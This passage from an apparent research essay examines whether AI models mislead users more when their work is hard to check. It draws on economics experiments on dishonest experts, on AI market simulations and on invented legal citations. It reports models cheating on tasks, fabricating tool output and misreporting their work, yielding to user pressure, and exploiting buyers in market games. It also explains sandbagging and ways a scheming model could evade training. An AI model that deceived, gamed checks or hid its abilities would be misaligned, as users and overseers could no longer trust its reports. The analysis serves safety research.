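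All this evidence comes from one heavy user's experience on unusual tasks. The author often left groups of agents running unsupervised on very difficult projects, and expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming where the user works closely with the model. The post includes an estimate that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on certain kinds of task, but doesn't compare rates between work that was easy to check and work that was hard to check. The same person judged which tasks were hard to check and which reports were misleading. On the other hand, the author could describe only the failures that were discovered, and would have missed more where checking was hard.

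The author also made predictions that could test the premise. They gave about a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems would be much rarer within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would almost disappear. These figures assume tasks about as difficult for future models as the author's tasks were for Opus 4.6. But the author thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree, automated tests are of no use, and checking might be little easier than doing the work (a cost ratio near 1). The prediction will also be hardest to check on those tasks.

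### Measurements on newer models

Anthropic's own tests give a more favourable picture. According to Redwood Research, someone who had read only the two models' system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes when it releases a model, would have expected much better behaviour than the author saw. The author attributes the difference partly to having used the models in unusual ways, and partly to Anthropic having improved the models on the particular measures it tracks. Commercial pressure to play down problems may also have contributed.

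*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test in which the model lacks a tool it needs for a request. Earlier models often invented the output of a command or database search that never ran. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8 per cent of cases, compared with 35.1 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 26.0 per cent for Opus 4.6.

That is a large improvement, but testers can easily recognise this falsehood because they know the tool doesn't exist. A user may find it much harder to tell whether a search took place. Redwood Research also points out that Mythos Preview, much like earlier models, still cheated about 20 per cent of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat.

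Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives mixed results. Anthropic used AI summaries to review more than a million records of the model's training and found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. But the model was substantially better at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour, and it did at least as well as recent models on every other measure of misleading users.

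Graders who can't see how uncertain a model is may well reward it for sounding sure, so the confident answers fit the training argument. They would be stronger evidence if they were more common on hard-to-check tasks, but the finding doesn't include that comparison.

Anthropic also had another model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of its assessment with internal discussions. According to Mythos 5, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them, and left out that Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic revised the text and said it planned to develop new measures of overconfidence and to study groups of agents. Redwood's author saw many of the worst problems in such groups, so good scores on the existing tests don't rule those problems out.

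Developers need to know the right answer before they can score a model's honesty, so honesty is easiest for them to measure and improve on tasks they can check. If the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks, scores will rise while people who use the model for hard-to-check work notice little change.

### When the model can't check the claim

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, directly varied how hard checking was for the model rather than for the user. They asked eight models 200 questions with extended reasoning off, and ran two of the models again at maximum reasoning. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed an answer or opinion for three turns, sometimes with a false argument or an emotional appeal. Where a question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. Two AI judges graded the 103,939 replies.

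For logic puzzles, verification cost was the smallest number of clues that together proved the user's answer wrong. If the user insisted that the Dane owned the dog, one clue might rule this out, or the model might have to combine a dozen. Yang and colleagues wrote an easy and a hard question for each puzzle with the same list of clues, so the two differed in little besides verification cost.

| What the user pushed | What it takes to refute it | How often models endorsed it at the end |
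|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | One lookup | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easy puzzle question | One clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a hard puzzle question | 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | No check exists | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | No check exists | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | No check exists | 77.0% |

Every model gave in more often on the hard puzzle questions than on the easy ones. On puzzles with 12 or 16 clues, the models adopted the wrong answer 48.0 per cent of the time, but that figure comes from only six questions, three at each level of difficulty. The user's style of argument made little difference, though plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals.

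The puzzle results are not evidence for the premise, because the effort of checking fell on the model and the experiment did not vary how easily the user could check the reply.

Much of the effect also came from questions the models couldn't answer. Yang and colleagues split the hard questions by whether each model could usually answer them before any pressure. Models adopted the user's answer in 35.5 per cent of conversations about questions they usually couldn't answer, but in only 3.5 per cent when they usually could. A model that couldn't solve the puzzle was often replacing its own wrong answer with the user's. This still misleads the user, who comes away more confident in a wrong answer when the honest reply would have been "I don't know".

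At maximum reasoning, the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, never adopted a wrong answer on a reasoning question. They also solved nearly all the hard puzzles before they were pressured. On those puzzles, the rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 19.2 per cent to zero for Sonnet 5 and from 12.5 per cent to zero for Luna. Sonnet 5's drop is partly due to missing data, because many of its replies on the largest problems exceeded the length limit. In the conversations that can be compared directly, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

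The results on questions that models could solve are evidence against a strong version of the premise. A hard puzzle is just as difficult for the user to check whether or not the model can solve it. If models gave in whenever the user was unlikely to catch them, they should have done so often on these puzzles, but they rarely did. This evidence is limited, though, because a program can grade logic puzzles. If developers used such programs in training, that training would have favored honest answers to puzzles, and the models may have learned something different about strategy memos.

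The rate also did not keep rising as checking became impossible. Models endorsed an exact figure for something unknowable less often than they endorsed a wrong answer to a hard puzzle. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages certain kinds of statement. A grader may not know how many grains of sand are on a beach, but she can easily see that a model shouldn't give an exact number. On disputed policies, endorsement ranged from 0.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 51.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a developer's choices can matter a great deal where nobody can check.

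For personal choices, there was no such rule against agreeing and no right answer. More reasoning reduced Sonnet 5's endorsement rate from 44.2 to 25.2 per cent but barely changed Luna's, which went from 91.0 to 89.6. These endorsements don't necessarily create false beliefs, since supporting someone's choice may be reasonable.

Yang and colleagues found that the type of question explained much more of the variation in agreement than the choice of model or the style of pressure. But their question types differ both in how hard answers are to check and in whether training discourages agreement, and the comparison includes personal choices, where the agreement rate was high. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how hard answers are to check, and the pairs of puzzle questions come closer to doing so.

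### Can a model hide its abilities on checkable tasks?

A model might also mislead people by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could hide a dangerous ability from its developers, or hold back its best ideas while appearing to cooperate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has suggested that this would rarely work on tasks people can check. His "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training methods to get a model to do a task it is capable of, provided they can check whether it has done the task and the model is not vastly more capable than humans.

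Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose developers have a computer they don't know how to hack, and a blue banana can appear on its screen only if someone hacks it. A model is able to hack it but is strongly motivated not to. The developers can't judge the model's methods, but they can see whether there is a banana, so they can reward any attempt that produces one. Training then only has to draw out an ability the model already has.

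Training can't reward success if the model tries only methods that it knows will fail, because every attempt then scores zero. If the model slips up and succeeds once in 100 attempts, 10,000 attempts yield about 100 successes to learn from. If it slips up only once in a billion attempts, those 10,000 will almost certainly yield none.

Developers who know how to do the task can get around this by training the model on demonstrations. That training might also change the model's goals, which a scheming model would want to avoid, so it would sandbag only when confident that nobody could demonstrate the task. It often couldn't be sure of that, especially if another AI might reveal how to do it. Carlsmith notes that in this case the risk of being found out deters the model, even if the training might still be too weak to force it to perform.

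A model could also be very sure of itself on some tasks. Suppose copies of a model share a secret phrase that signals them to attack. Developers could check a suspected phrase by showing it to another copy and watching what it does. But nobody outside the group could demonstrate the right answer, and the model could almost entirely avoid producing the phrase in training. Another possible exception is gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training to protect its behaviour. That might let it sandbag even on tasks that people know how to do.

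The hypothesis also depends on what "can do" means. If the phrase means that the model would do the task after a little training, the hypothesis is almost true by definition. It becomes a real claim if "can do" means that the model would succeed if it were trying.

Carlsmith counts a task as checkable even if many people need a long time to check it, even with help from AI, so a task with a cost ratio of 1 or more could qualify. Developers do the checking, and they can spread the cost over many users. At $900 a check, grading 2,000 training examples costs $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, and every later user might benefit without checking anything. But grading a million attempts would cost $900 million.

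If the hypothesis is true, models may be unable to hide what they can do even on some tasks that are hard for users to check. We still couldn't infer how often models mislead people on tasks that nobody can check, because a model might be honest there anyway. Carlsmith isn't sure whether the hypothesis is true and proposed it as a question for research. Anthropic found little sign of sandbagging in Opus 5, which is mildly reassuring, although a model that was good at sandbagging would also show little sign of it.

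### Changing only the cost of checking

The best evidence so far that harder checking produces more deception comes from Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots, which misled customers far more when trained with raters who had to guess how a purchase would turn out. That supports the training argument, but it doesn't establish that today's leading models mislead people more in medicine or policy analysis than in programming. Redwood gives the most direct description of such a pattern, but it is anecdotal.

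A better test would keep the task and the available information the same and change only how much work it takes a person to check. Coding agents would suit this, because a log can record everything they do. Researchers could train several copies of one model on the same tasks with the same scoring rules. For half the copies, each claim in the agent's report would link to the relevant line of the log, so a human grader could check it in a minute. For the other half, graders would get the same log as one long file, and checking a claim might take an hour. All the graders would have the same limited time.

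The researchers would then give every copy new tasks and compare its reports with the logs. They should count only false claims about what the agent itself had done, such as having run a test. A model needs little skill to report these actions accurately, so inability would be a poor explanation for errors. If easy checking led to false claims in 2 per cent of reports and hard checking in 6 per cent, about 380 reports from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Training runs vary, so each group would need several copies of the model.

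This would test whether the difficulty of checking matters when it falls on the graders. To test whether the user's difficulty matters too, the researchers could tell each copy in half of the new tasks that the user had the linked log, and in the other half that she had only the enormous file. If the copies made more false claims when checking was harder for the user, sorting settings by how hard they are for users to check would help predict where models deceive. If the rate stayed the same, a model's honesty would depend on how it was graded in training, and the user's difficulty would affect only how many of its false claims she caught.

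## What do human markets for unverifiable advice show?

Drivers, patients and investors depend on people who know more than they do. Economists have measured how often these experts cheat and tested what stops them. Since 2025, some have repeated the experiments with language models as the experts.

### Three ways to cheat a driver

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, explain the standard framework, which Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer published in 2006, with the example of a leaking cooler in a car. Some drivers need a new cooler, while others need only a new gasket, which is a cheap seal. The mechanic knows which, but the driver doesn't, so he can cheat her in three ways:

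- Undertreatment: he replaces the gasket when the cooler is broken, and the leak returns after a few days.
- Overtreatment: he fits a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough.
- Overcharging: he fits a gasket and bills her for a cooler.

AI work has rough counterparts. A coding agent might deliver a patch that doesn't fix the bug, rewrite a whole program to correct one line, or claim credit for tests it never ran.

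In the framework, two rules might protect the driver. Under liability, the mechanic has to solve her problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under verifiability, she can see which repair he made and he can charge only for that one, which rules out overcharging. This verification is narrow, because she can see the new cooler but not whether she needed it.

In theory, either rule can stop all three kinds of cheating, because it changes the prices mechanics charge. Under liability, they end up charging the same price for both repairs. A mechanic then gains nothing by lying about which one he made, and fitting an unnecessary cooler only costs him money. Under verifiability, drivers should prefer a mechanic who makes the same profit on both repairs, since he has no reason to choose the wrong one. These results depend on further assumptions, such as the driver being unable to refuse a repair once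 the mechanic has recommended it.

### An experiment with 936 people

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, who played for money in groups of four sellers and four buyers. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer had a minor or a major problem with equal probability, and solving it was worth 10 points to her. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. The seller set a price for each treatment, and the buyer then decided whether to trade. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

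With neither rule, the market should collapse. A selfish seller would always give the cheaper treatment and charge the higher price. That treatment works half the time, so it is worth an average of 5 points to the buyer. With whole-number prices, she should pay no more than 3. At that price the seller makes 1 point, less than he gets for staying out.

With verifiability, the seller should charge 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one. He makes 4 points on either, so he gains nothing by lying, and the buyer pays an average of 8 for something worth 10. With liability, he should charge 8 whatever the problem, which leaves the buyer equally well off. Either rule should therefore produce every possible trade without waste.

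In the basic version of the experiment, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random, and buyers couldn't recognise sellers they had met before. The results were:

| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
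| Overcharging for minor problems | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Buyer's average points per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability worked much as the theory predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. The theory predicted that verifiability would raise the market from collapse to full efficiency, yet trade, undertreatment and total gains did not differ significantly from those in the market with neither rule. Buyers in both of those markets would have earned more by staying out.

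The market with neither rule also did better than the theory predicted, because some sellers were honest at their own expense. In that market, 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

### Why seeing the treatment didn't help

Verifiability failed partly because sellers didn't set the prices that would have kept them honest. Only about 4 per cent of offers gave them equal profits on both treatments, while about 95 per cent made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common offer was 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earned the seller 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. These prices look fair because an honest seller would earn as much as the buyer on average. But a buyer with a major problem who gets the cheap treatment loses 6 points, even though she can see which treatment she got.

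Even equal profits didn't guarantee honesty. With verifiability alone, sellers whose prices earned them the same profit on either treatment overtreated 40 per cent of the buyers with minor problems, compared with 5 per cent across all offers. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers dislike earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller makes 2 points either way. A buyer with a minor problem keeps 6 points if he is honest but only 2 if he gives her the expensive treatment, so overtreating her leaves them with equal earnings. But the 40 per cent figure comes from very few cases, because the 44 sellers made only about 28 such offers in 16 rounds and many of those didn't lead to a sale.

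Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe another explanation, from Hilger's model. If customers don't know what each repair costs the seller, they can't tell which prices would remove his reason to cheat. That is probably true of many garages, but it can't explain the laboratory result, because everyone in the experiment knew the costs.

The buyers in this experiment had a free and perfect way to check which treatment they received, but not which one they needed. A log proving that an AI agent read forty documents has the same limitation, since the agent may have chosen the wrong documents.

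### When buyers can remember and choose

Buyers saw their earnings after every round, so those with major problems learned immediately if the treatment had failed. Without liability, sellers still undertreated more than half of these buyers. The feedback gave sellers little reason to behave better, because buyers didn't know who had cheated them and could respond only by trading less. After adequate treatment, 57 per cent of buyers traded in the next round, compared with 32 per cent after undertreatment.

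In other versions, buyers could recognise sellers and remember how past trades had gone. When neither rule applied, this reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent and increased trade from 45 to 63 per cent. But undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56 per cent, so buyers trusted sellers more even though the sellers were no more likely to solve a major problem.

Reputation had a larger effect in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always needed high quality and so always noticed if they didn't get it. Dulleck and colleagues think this difference may explain their weaker result. In their experiment, a buyer with a minor problem was satisfied with the cheap treatment and couldn't learn whether the seller would have given her the same treatment for a major one. The explanation fits the idea that feedback protects buyers only when it reveals cheating, but the experiments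 differed in other ways too.

Letting buyers choose among four sellers lowered prices by about two points and raised trade in every condition. Buyers could compare the sellers' prices before choosing, but not their honesty, and competition didn't make sellers more honest. With neither rule, undertreatment was 73 per cent when sellers competed and 53 per cent when they didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant.

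### Liability as a substitute for checking

Under liability, a buyer doesn't have to check whether a treatment will work, because the seller has to make it work. He may still lie about what he did. In the experiment, liable sellers overcharged 75 per cent of the time when they could, but this cost buyers little because the two prices were usually close together.

A more recent laboratory experiment also found frequent lying under liability. In *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) imposed a heavy penalty on experts who gave the basic treatment for a severe problem. Customers couldn't see which treatment they received. About 60 per cent of experts exaggerated mild problems, and only 5.45 per cent never lied. Customers accepted roughly 80 per cent of the high-priced offers yet still came out ahead on average, so liability can reduce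 the harm from deception even when deception remains common.

Dulleck and colleagues' result is a best case, though, because their software prevented liable sellers from undertreating anyone. It shows how much buyers gain when undertreatment is impossible, but not how well courts or contracts would prevent it.

Real liability still requires someone to establish the truth, but only after a failure. Suppose a company buys 1,000 pieces of work and 20 of them fail. Checking all 1,000 beforehand at $900 each would cost $900,000, while investigating the 20 failures, even at $5,000 each, would cost $100,000. If the seller then has to pay for the damage, the company is protected at a ninth of the price.

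Liability works only if failures are visible and the company can prove their cause. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that medical treatment can fail through bad luck, and a patient may know it has failed without being able to prove it. A repaired car may leak again weeks later because of the original fault or a new one. A longer guarantee covers more of the slow failures, but also makes the mechanic pay for unrelated faults and gives the driver less reason to take care of the car. Liability is therefore weaker when feedback is late, and it doesn't help a driver who was sold new brakes he didn't need, because the brakes work.

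### Fraud outside the laboratory

In one field experiment described in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty of them, or 27.8 per cent, recommended treatment. They did so more often when the patient appeared to have lower socioeconomic status. The researchers counted every recommendation of treatment as fraud, but some dentists may have sincerely disagreed about what the patient needed. The patient told some dentists that he had put his X-ray online and was waiting for another opinion, but this barely changed the rate, which was 27 per cent among those dentists and 29 per cent among the others.

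Rates like these don't show that the difficulty of checking causes fraud, because they don't compare customers who differ in how well they can check or how much they care. Kerschbamer and colleagues made this kind of comparison for computer repairs in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but it rose by more than 80 per cent when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay. Shops replaced more parts than necessary and charged for more hours than they had worked. In a survey, repair shops mainly attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about the cost.

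Surgery provides similar evidence. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Families with a doctor can judge a recommendation more easily, although they may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

Reputation seems to work best on what customers can see. In an experiment by Henry Schneider, a driver told some garages that he was new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and others that he was about to leave. The garages that expected him to return charged 37 per cent less for the diagnosis, but there was no evidence that they made fewer unnecessary repairs or missed fewer real faults.

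The comparisons involving insurance and doctors' families support the claim that sellers deceive people more when they expect less scrutiny. They are better evidence than the 936-person experiment, which varied whether overcharging was possible but not how much effort it took to check.

### A language model as the expert

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same costs and probabilities in a single round with four competing experts and four buyers. Some groups included only people recruited online. In others, people bought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, which set prices and chose treatments on behalf of a person who would keep the profit.

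The model was told that its only objective was to maximise its own payoff and that its choices affected real people's earnings. Without liability, it gave every buyer the cheap treatment and always charged the higher price when it could choose. Most human experts were honest, and about 30 per cent intended to cheat at least one of four buyers.

The table gives the total points earned by four buyers and four experts when the version of Claude used had received no data from earlier games. Four buyers who all stayed out would earn 6.4 points in total.

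| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with human experts | 7.4 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Buyers with Claude | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Human experts | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude's owners | 5.2 | 4.1 | 12.4 |

With neither rule, 66 per cent of buyers approached a human expert, compared with 44 to 50 per cent who approached versions of Claude. Under liability, this difference disappeared, and the markets achieved about the same share of the possible gains. But the benefits were still divided differently, because this version of Claude charged more and kept most of the surplus.

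One version of Claude had also seen 300 choices by human buyers. When buyers could verify which treatment they received, it set prices of 4 and 8, which gave it the same profit on both treatments and should have signalled honesty. It attracted as many buyers as human experts did. It then gave all of them the cheap treatment, even though the expensive one would have been just as profitable.

Erlei told the model to care only about money and gave the people no such instruction, so this is not a fair comparison of human and AI honesty. Erlei tried other instructions when models also played the buyers. With no stated objective, Claude still cheated readily. When told to care about fairness or about the total earnings of both sides, it was mostly honest in the market with neither rule. But when told to maximise total earnings under liability, it still overcharged 92 per cent of the time. Overcharging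 moves money from buyer to seller and leaves the total unchanged, so the instruction gave the model no reason to avoid it.

In another part of the study, human experts could let Claude act for them. Most did, and more did when they could choose its objective. In the market with neither rule, 53 per cent of experts picked a self-interested model when buyers couldn't see their choice. When buyers could see it, only 11 per cent did, and the share who picked a model that maximised total earnings rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Buyers' average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. An honest description of the system helped buyers without any check on its individual decisions. But Erlei guaranteed that the description was true, and in an ordinary market a selfish expert could falsely claim to use a fair model.

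### Markets made up of AI agents

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. With neither rule and only one round, sellers always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, whether they had no stated objective or were told to maximise their own payoff. Telling sellers to care about fairness or total earnings removed most of the cheating.

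In markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all buyers began to trade, but most sellers who had not been told to consider the buyer kept cheating. Buyers looked at whether prices were low and largely ignored whether those prices gave the seller a reason to undertreat them.

Verifiability again did not help. When sellers had no stated objective, it reduced a market's total earnings over 16 rounds from $234 to $129 if buyers couldn't recognise the sellers, and from $322 to $242 if they could.

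The effect of letting buyers recognise sellers depended on the sellers' instructions. With neither rule in place, it raised the buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when sellers were told to maximise their own payoff. Buyers who stayed out for all 16 rounds would have earned $102. Erlei and Meub simulated only 15 markets per condition, so these results are weak evidence of how other models or prompts would behave.

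The sellers' objective mattered much more than reputation or verifiability. Without either, markets whose sellers cared about fairness or total earnings produced $340 to $350 over 16 rounds, out of a possible $384. But sellers who maximised total earnings often charged less than the treatment cost them and lost money, so a real business would be unlikely to keep using them.

Both studies prompted the models to find a strategy for a game. A model may treat overcharging in a game as a permitted move and still refuse to overcharge a patient. The results show that a model can exploit a buyer's ignorance, and that a sentence in its instructions can largely determine whether it does. The studies don't measure how often deployed models do this without being asked.

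### A chatbot with a fund to promote

Banks and shops can also tell a model what to recommend. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested what happens when they do. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary share index but charged different fees. For the amount each person had decided to invest, one fund was better however the index performed. A chatbot running GPT-5 mini promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random.

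Compared with people who received no advice, participants were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it and 29.3 points less likely to choose it when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. In that version, another participant played the bank and received a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund.

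Human advisers who earned a commission also influenced people, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The share of people who chose the better fund was 9.9 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted it than when these advisers did. For the worse fund, the difference was 13.6 points. Most of these advisers were not professionals. People who said they worked as financial advisers were more persuasive, but still less so than the chatbot.

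Investors didn't have to predict the index to check this advice. Suppose fund A takes $1 from each payment and 5 per cent of the final value, while fund B takes $3 and 2 per cent. Of a $100 payment, A leaves $99 × 0.95, or $94.05, and B leaves $97 × 0.98, or $95.06. Growth in the index multiplies both amounts equally, so B is better. For a $40 payment, A is better. Checking the advice takes the same calculation as choosing a fund, so the cost ratio is about 1, but anyone who knows the method can do it in a minute.

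The experiment shows that people may follow bad advice even when they could check it with little effort. It didn't vary how hard the advice was to check, so we can't conclude from it whether the chatbot would mislead more people about a harder decision. It also isn't evidence that models favour expensive funds without being told to, since the researchers told the chatbot which fund to promote.

### What carries over to AI

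The human evidence gives only limited support to the argument that people should trust a language model less than a dentist or financial adviser because a model can't lose clients, a licence or a career for being dishonest. Reputation did little to prevent undertreatment in the laboratory, and more than a quarter of the Swiss dentists recommended unnecessary treatment despite having a profession to protect. Some of the students in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment were honest throughout, even though they had no licences to lose.

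That variety among people protects clients, because a client who consults several human advisers may find an honest one, whereas copies of a model that misleads her will all give her the same bad advice. Suppose 30 per cent of human advisers would mislead a client about a particular product, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain model would do so. If 10,000 clients each consult one adviser, the expected number misled is 3,000 in either case, but the model will mislead either all of them or none.

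Copying also makes some remedies easier. A researcher who finds that one copy promotes a bad fund has learned something about every copy with the same instructions. The company can then correct all the copies at once, which no regulator can do with 10,000 human advisers.

A model has nothing to lose, so liability has to fall on a firm, which can change the model's instructions or stop using it. Whether the firm does so depends on how often its customers can prove a loss. Suppose it earns $50 each time its chatbot sells an unsuitable product, and has to pay $2,000 to each customer who proves she was misled. Selling the product is profitable as long as fewer than 2.5 per cent of buyers prove this. If the product is a retirement fund, few will, because decades of returns may not be enough to show that the advice was bad.

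A firm could instead be liable for what it told the model to do. The investors in Bayreuth saw only the chatbot's arguments, but its prompt specified which fund to promote. An auditor with access to that prompt could find the bias in a minute, without waiting until the investors retired to see how the fund performed. Checking the prompt would not reveal a bias the model had learned in training, because that bias would not be written there.

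## When does a cheap check fail to protect?

Deception can still harm a user who could easily check an AI's output if she doesn't check it, checks the wrong thing, or checks too late to prevent the damage.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Anyone can check for this mistake for free. CourtListener, a database from the non-profit Free Law Project, has a tool that looks up a citation and finds the case if it exists. Developers can also have software compare every citation in a brief with the more than 18 million in the database.

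People keep making the mistake anyway. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects legal decisions about material that AI invented, and had found 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

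The true number of filings with invented material must be higher, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. But American state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, and Charlotin doesn't consider the problem a major one. His quarterly count has also fallen, from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, which he attributes largely to better models.

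A model that invents a case probably does so whether or not anyone will look it up, so most of these invented cases are errors rather than deception. They are still useful evidence because a free check would have exposed many of them.

One of the filings was an emergency motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, submitted in April 2026 in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. It contained fabricated citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). A senior partner apologised to the judge ten days later. He admitted that the firm had not properly reviewed the citations or followed its own protocols, Bloomberg Law reported in *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm's standard review process had also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's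 *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. The opposing lawyers, at Boies Schiller Flexner, flagged them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. They had a good reason to look, since a fake citation embarrasses the other side.

A check that is quick for one citation can take a long time for a whole brief. If a lawyer needs two minutes to look up a case and ten more to read the relevant passage, checking 40 citations for fakes takes 80 minutes, and reading the passages as well brings the total to eight hours.

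Suppose one in 200 AI citations is fake. A brief with 40 citations then has an 18 per cent chance of containing a fake. If the lawyer expects a $1,000 fine when someone notices, skipping the check costs her at most about $180 on average, while the 80 minutes it would take may be worth $400. The damage to her reputation might persuade her to check, but her client, the other side and the court bear much of the loss, as the employer does in Huang and colleagues' model. Software that looks up all 40 citations at once would make the check worthwhile even if she cared only about the fine.

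A judge in Louisiana imposed a fine of that size on a lawyer in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in the lawyer's first draft. He asked Claude, the chatbot he had used to write it, to correct them, and then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were misrepresented or missing from the cited decisions. The lawyer knew that the chatbot had invented quotations in this brief, but he still believed that the corrected version was accurate.

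### Deferring to the machine

Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s divided automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, into two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, as the Louisiana lawyer did. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't warn them.

Automation bias is hard to distinguish from a mistaken belief about how often the system is wrong. Someone who thinks that one citation in 10,000 is fake may reasonably skip the check. The savings-plan experiment by Greubel and colleagues comes closest to separating the two, because people followed bad advice that was easy to check for anyone who knew the method. But they may have followed it because the chatbot argued well. Marcoccia and colleagues' film-trivia experiments also suggest excessive deference, but did not test whether an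 easier check would have reduced it.

The maze experiment in which wrong paths turned blue suggests a limit to automation bias, since people seem not to defer to a machine when they can't help seeing its mistake. But a fake citation looks just like a real one, so a lawyer has to decide to look it up before she has any reason to doubt it.

Scientists also neglect to look up references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. A narrower audit, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers over about three years. The totals differ so much partly because the audits covered different papers, and probably also because they used different tests for fabrication.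 Any reader could look up a reference after publication, yet publishers had not responded to the problem in 98.4 per cent of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

### More code than people can review

People can also stop checking because there is too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The company met the goal after ten months, and by then AI had written about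 90 per cent of the pull requests.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company relied increasingly on automated reviewers to make up the difference:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
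| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

A typical human reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the percentages and the growth in volume cover the same period, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. They also got about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. The decline in review therefore looks more like the result of a shortage of time than of automation bias.

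The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and a developer's own share did not rise after they started using AI. We would expect more reversals if skipped reviews were letting in many bad changes. Developers also did not seem to be rushing to repair their AI-written pull requests. In the following one or two weeks, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

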